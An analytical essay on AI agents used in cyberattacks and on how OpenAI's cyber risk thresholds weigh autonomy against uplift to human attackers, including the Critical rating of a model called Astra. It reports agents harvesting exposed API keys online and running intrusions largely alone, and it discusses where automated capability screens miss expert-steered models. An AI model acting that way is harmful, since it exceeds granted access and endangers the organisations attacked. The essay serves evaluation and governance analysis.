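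Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they had since found signs of activity similar to the July break-in before and after the period they first studied. Some agents had searched the web for exposed API keys (passcodes that let software use online services) and used them. These agents didn't have to escape from a sandbox, so a test that only measures whether an agent can do that would have missed this behaviour.

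### Do the categories still hold?

Dividing attackers by skill may stop making sense if anyone can run a capable agent. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious uses of Cairn, the same free tool that the suspected spies used. One e-commerce hacker stole credit card data with it, and another hacker tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Fagerland thought some of the e-commerce hacker's break-ins were too sophisticated to be "script kiddie stuff", even though the agents had done nearly all the work. An investigator who sees only the attack might be unable to tell whether a novice or an expert was behind it.

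Reported attacks are becoming more autonomous. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, listed 289 attacks with stated or suspected AI use by 17 November 2026. AI only assisted a person in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The last two groups made up none of the cases from 2024, 16% of those from 2025 and 45% of those from 2026. These are counts of published reports, and attacks run by agents may be more likely to make the news. The 197 assisted attacks also weren't necessarily steered by experts, since the person could have been a beginner asking for a phishing email.

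The main counterargument is that choosing targets, staying hidden and using stolen access still take skill. The suspected spies' agent, for example, would have had no reason to pick human rights groups or chip suppliers by itself. Someone also had to know that the passwords collected beforehand would be useful.

These tools have been particularly weak at concealment. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity", ETV Bharat reports, and researchers discovered several of the campaigns because the attackers' own servers were open to the internet. The agent working for the operator with more than 460 targets caused the exposure itself. When asked to share files, it made the operator's entire working folder public, including passwords, target lists and records of its own attacks. An experienced attacker would probably have avoided this mistake, and this operator had been careful elsewhere. However,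 careless attackers are easier to find, so they are bound to be overrepresented in the campaigns that researchers discovered.

Attackers can also struggle to use the access they gain. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* describes an attacker who stole data from South Korean financial organisations in autumn 2026, then asked Claude where criminals usually sell such data. The attacker also asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results. GTG-1002 seems to have had less difficulty, since Anthropic found signs that it passed its access on to other teams.

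This reply is persuasive about profit and long-term spying, but less so about harm. The South Korean group earned almost nothing, yet it threatened 38 organisations and stole millions of records. A novice who only wants to destroy a company's files doesn't need a buyer or lasting secrecy.

Agents may also take over some of the remaining work. GTG-1002 already had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, and Google's researchers expect less human involvement as the tools improve. Professional criminals have less to learn than novices. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers already have the expertise that company testers needed to get good results from the new models. A more capable agent mainly helps professionals compromise more victims per hour of work, but it can let novices carry out attacks they couldn't manage otherwise.

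## Which mode do developers' safety thresholds rest on?

A model reaches OpenAI's most serious cyber threshold by attacking well-defended systems without human help, so evidence that it makes expert attackers far more effective would not be enough. Evidence of how much a model helps people can count for more at the level below. In 2025, OpenAI removed the only level that gave a figure for how much a model speeds attackers up.

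A developer's safety framework requires it to add protections or stop development when a model crosses a capability threshold. The threshold's wording matters because it determines which test results count as evidence. Each developer writes its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits Meta's framework with influencing how OpenAI chooses which risks to track, and notes that OpenAI's internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Neither remark concerns cyber thresholds, so OpenAI's wording doesn't show what other developers require.

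### From productivity to automation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of cyber risk. A model reached Medium if it made attackers more productive on key tasks, and OpenAI's example was a time saving of more than twofold. Testing for such a productivity gain requires an uplift study. High and Critical required the model to work "without human intervention".

The Medium level had little practical effect, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release any model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. A model that made experts ten times as fast but needed one correction from them in every attack would have reached five times the example figure. It would still have been rated Medium, because it couldn't finish an attack alone.

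OpenAI justified ranking autonomy higher by arguing that a model able to produce valuable exploits by itself would be useful to attackers of many skill levels, whereas a productivity gain helps people who can already attack. But ten experts working ten times as fast do the work of a hundred, and the 2023 levels could not reflect that increase.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work, and rewrote the other two. A model now reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The word "including" makes these two kinds of automation examples, so other kinds of evidence could also count. For instance, if the bottleneck is a shortage of experts, a model that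 makes each expert ten times as fast arguably removes it.

Critical has no such opening. A model can reach it in two ways:

- by finding zero-days and building working exploits for them, at every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and without human intervention
- by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal"

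The 2023 version of the first condition had demanded success "across all software projects", which probably no model could ever have demonstrated.

In the same 2025 document, OpenAI instead bases its High threshold for biology on uplift. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. One plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely through a computer, while making a biological weapon requires physical work in a laboratory.

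OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published safety framework under California's frontier AI law and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its middle cyber tier repeats most of the wording of the High threshold but begins with "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". It therefore treats the same automation as help to people, whereas the High threshold treats it as a property of the model.

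| Document and level | What the model has to do | Concerned with |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Medium | Make attackers markedly more productive | Help to people |
| 2023, High | Develop valuable exploits alone, or carry out a detailed strategy alone | Autonomy, with help allowed beforehand in the second case |
| 2023, Critical | Exploit any software alone, or attack from a goal | Autonomy |
| 2025, High | Remove bottlenecks, including by automation | Mostly autonomy, with room for help |
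| 2025, Critical | Exploit many hardened systems alone, or attack from a goal | Autonomy |
| Governance framework, Tier 1 | Match public resources or assist with known methods | Help to people |
| Governance framework, Tier 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks | Both |
| Governance framework, Tier 3 | The same as Critical in 2025 | Autonomy |

Tier 2 would be hard to apply literally because it doesn't specify which kind of small group OpenAI means. The agent's solve rate alone is a fair estimate of uplift for a small organisation with no security skills, but not for a small team of professional criminals.

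### Still the 2025 wording

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It seems not to have done so. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it quoted the 2025 conditions. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework and find an approach that goes beyond it. Two weeks later, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, again under the 2025 conditions.

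OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework since then. Its *Safety* page lists none among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2 Critical under the same framework when the model came out in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The changes OpenAI described in August mostly concern monitoring, alignment and the security of its research systems. They would affect what happens after a model crosses a threshold more than how OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed one.

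### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" on 7 August to "meets" on 1 September. It based the decision on automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, which support different parts of the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because a model may have seen published flaws in its training data, OpenAI also built a newer version with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All are in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

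These benchmarks are good evidence of autonomy but poor evidence about zero-days, because the flaws were already known. A model that failed them would be unlikely to meet the threshold, but passing shows only that a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI likewise notes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. During the newer benchmark, however, Astra found two zero-days that nobody had planted and used them in an attack.

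The scores are also averages, whereas the threshold concerns what a model "can" do. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra took control in 31.5% of attempts on what appears to be the same benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%. One attempt at each of the 20 flaws couldn't produce a score of 31.5%, so the testers must have made repeated attempts. The figure could mean that GPT-6 Astra always exploits about six of the flaws and never the rest, or that it exploits each flaw about a third of the time. In the second case, it could exploit all 20 with enough attempts. The threshold doesn't include a required success rate, so it is unclear how to treat the two cases.

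The expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system supplied most of the missing evidence about zero-days. They count towards a threshold about autonomy only because the experts were not allowed to share their own ideas with Astra. If the experts had chosen which leads Astra pursued, the same two break-ins would have been impressive but nearly irrelevant to that threshold.

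| Result | If the threshold is about working without help | If the threshold is about helping experts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds alone | Direct evidence that the model meets it, at least on that target | Weak, since the experts might have succeeded without it |
| The agent fails alone | Some evidence against, unless the budget or tools were poor | Very weak, since the model might still help |
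| An expert and the model succeed | Weak, since the expert may have supplied what the model lacked | Useful only beside a result for experts without the model |
| An expert and the model fail | Fairly strong evidence against, unless the expert got in the way | Suggests no decisive help, though the model may have saved time |

The threshold sets no number for "many", and two hardened products do not obviously qualify. OpenAI therefore made a judgement, which its framework allows because the company weighs all the available evidence rather than mechanically applying a pass mark. The case for the second route to Critical was also incomplete in September. Astra started from little more than a goal, but the browser attack needed someone to open a file and the operating system attack began from an existing user account. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are better evidence of a long attack from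 a goal alone, although those agents began inside the network.

How strongly the results for GPT-6.2 count against a Critical rating depends on the wording of the condition. Infobae reports that in Irregular's tests no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Those failures would have been a serious argument against a Critical rating under the 2023 condition, which covered all software, but they don't count for much under the 2025 condition, because a model can fail against the best-protected systems and still defeat many hardened ones.

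OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is looser than the threshold itself. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published when Astra came out, describes a model that can find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". Rapid7's heavily steered SharePoint project would fit that summary, since nobody guided each step, but it wouldn't meet the threshold. Anyone relying on the summary could think a steered result is enough for Critical.

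OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for cyber evaluations that informed the Critical assessment and for "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which tests mattered to the decision. It would help more if every developer also stated what people were allowed to do during each test.

### Should developers have to study people?

An autonomy threshold protects reasonably well against novices who hand the whole job to an agent and against agents that attack without being asked. It protects less well against experts who steer the model, because a model can be very useful to them long before it can work alone.

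Aguirre and colleagues make recommendations that would help to close this gap. They want researchers to treat studies of people working with AI as a standard part of assessing cyber capability, and to agree on common uplift benchmarks with shared tools for collecting the data. They also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. This would be less demanding than requiring a randomised trial for every model, since a developer could rely on a smaller study or on someone else's.

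OpenAI's documents offer some support for this. Its governance framework defines the cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and how far a model lowers a barrier depends on what people could do before. Under the 2025 framework, testers should also approximate everything the imagined adversary could get out of a model. They should use the strongest settings, the best available agent software and a version that almost never refuses, and should consider extra training if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. The list doesn't include a skilled operator, though some adversaries have one.

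Delay is probably the best argument against a requirement. RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, about eight months after the work with participants began. If a trial on the same schedule began when GPT-6 Astra was released, on 3 September 2026, its results would come out in May 2027, too late to inform the decision to release Astra. The system card for GPT-6.2 appeared 75 days after Astra, so attackers would have had newer models for months by then.

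Old results keep some value if the relationship between what a model does alone and what it does for people stays stable. Within weeks of the trial's publication, RAND reported that it had successfully rerun the challenges with newer agents, which gives reason to doubt that the relationship is stable. A regulator who had treated the trial as a measure of current risk would have been badly misled.

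Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. The biology trial described earlier cost $1.9 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and it delayed parts of its research by weeks to tighten security. A company willing to do that could pay for a trial. A small developer might not be able to, and finding enough experts would be difficult for anyone.

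A developer could run a small trial, find no significant difference and present the model as harmless, even though a trial of that size could miss a large effect. For example, if a trial has 157 people in two equal groups and 30% succeed without the model, the model would have to raise the success rate to about 52% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

A small study can still rule out a very large effect. If 30% of each group succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −14 to +14 percentage points. That range includes a worrying amount of help but excludes a doubling of the success rate. Reporting rules should therefore require the upper end of the interval as well as the average. This would discourage developers from running deliberately tiny studies, because fewer participants would produce a higher upper end.

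A reporting rule would also have limited effect while Critical remains a threshold about autonomy. A developer could report enormous uplift for experts without having to do anything further under Critical. The figure would matter for High, where it could be evidence that the model removes a bottleneck, and it would inform governments and defenders. For the figure to affect safeguards at Critical, developers would have to add a condition about help to people, as OpenAI has done for biology.

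### Screening first

The usual compromise is to test every model automatically and bring in experts only when the results approach a threshold. Roughly following this approach, OpenAI's 2025 framework puts every model it covers through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset warning levels. An internal safety group reviews the results. It can decide that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include testing by human experts or outside organisations.

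This order makes sense for a threshold about autonomy. A model that does poorly alone on easier tasks is unlikely to break into hardened systems alone, if the tests give it good tools and a large enough budget. The order is much riskier for a threshold about helping people, because it may clear models that perform well only when an expert steers them.

In *AutoPenBench*, GPT-4o solved 21% of the tasks alone and 64% with a person directing it. A screen that tests models alone, with a warning level of 50%, would have cleared it. If steering can add about 42 points, as it did there, testers would have to lower the warning level to about 8% to catch every model that could reach 50% with a person. They would then have to examine so many models that the screen would save little work.

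Testers could instead steer a few of the models that pass the screen. OpenAI's framework mentions periodic deep dives to check that its automated tests are reliable, and these could serve this purpose. But choosing the models at random wouldn't work well. If one model in ten is strong only when steered, testers who examine two of the ten have a 20% chance of picking it.

Failed runs give better clues about which models to send for expert testing. An agent that repeatedly gets most of the way through an attack, or that succeeds after one prewritten hint, is a more promising candidate than one that fails at the start. Both signs are easy to collect, because the records of failed runs already exist and hints can be added to an automated test. Developers who relied on these signs would still miss a model whose problem only a specialist would know how to fix.

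The expert stage can be smaller than a full trial. A few experts could spend two or three weeks steering the agent on the hardest tasks it had failed, which would have fitted within the 25 days that OpenAI took to decide about Astra. Such a test couldn't measure uplift, but it could show that a model below the autonomy threshold becomes dangerous when experts steer it, in time for the developer to restrict access before release.
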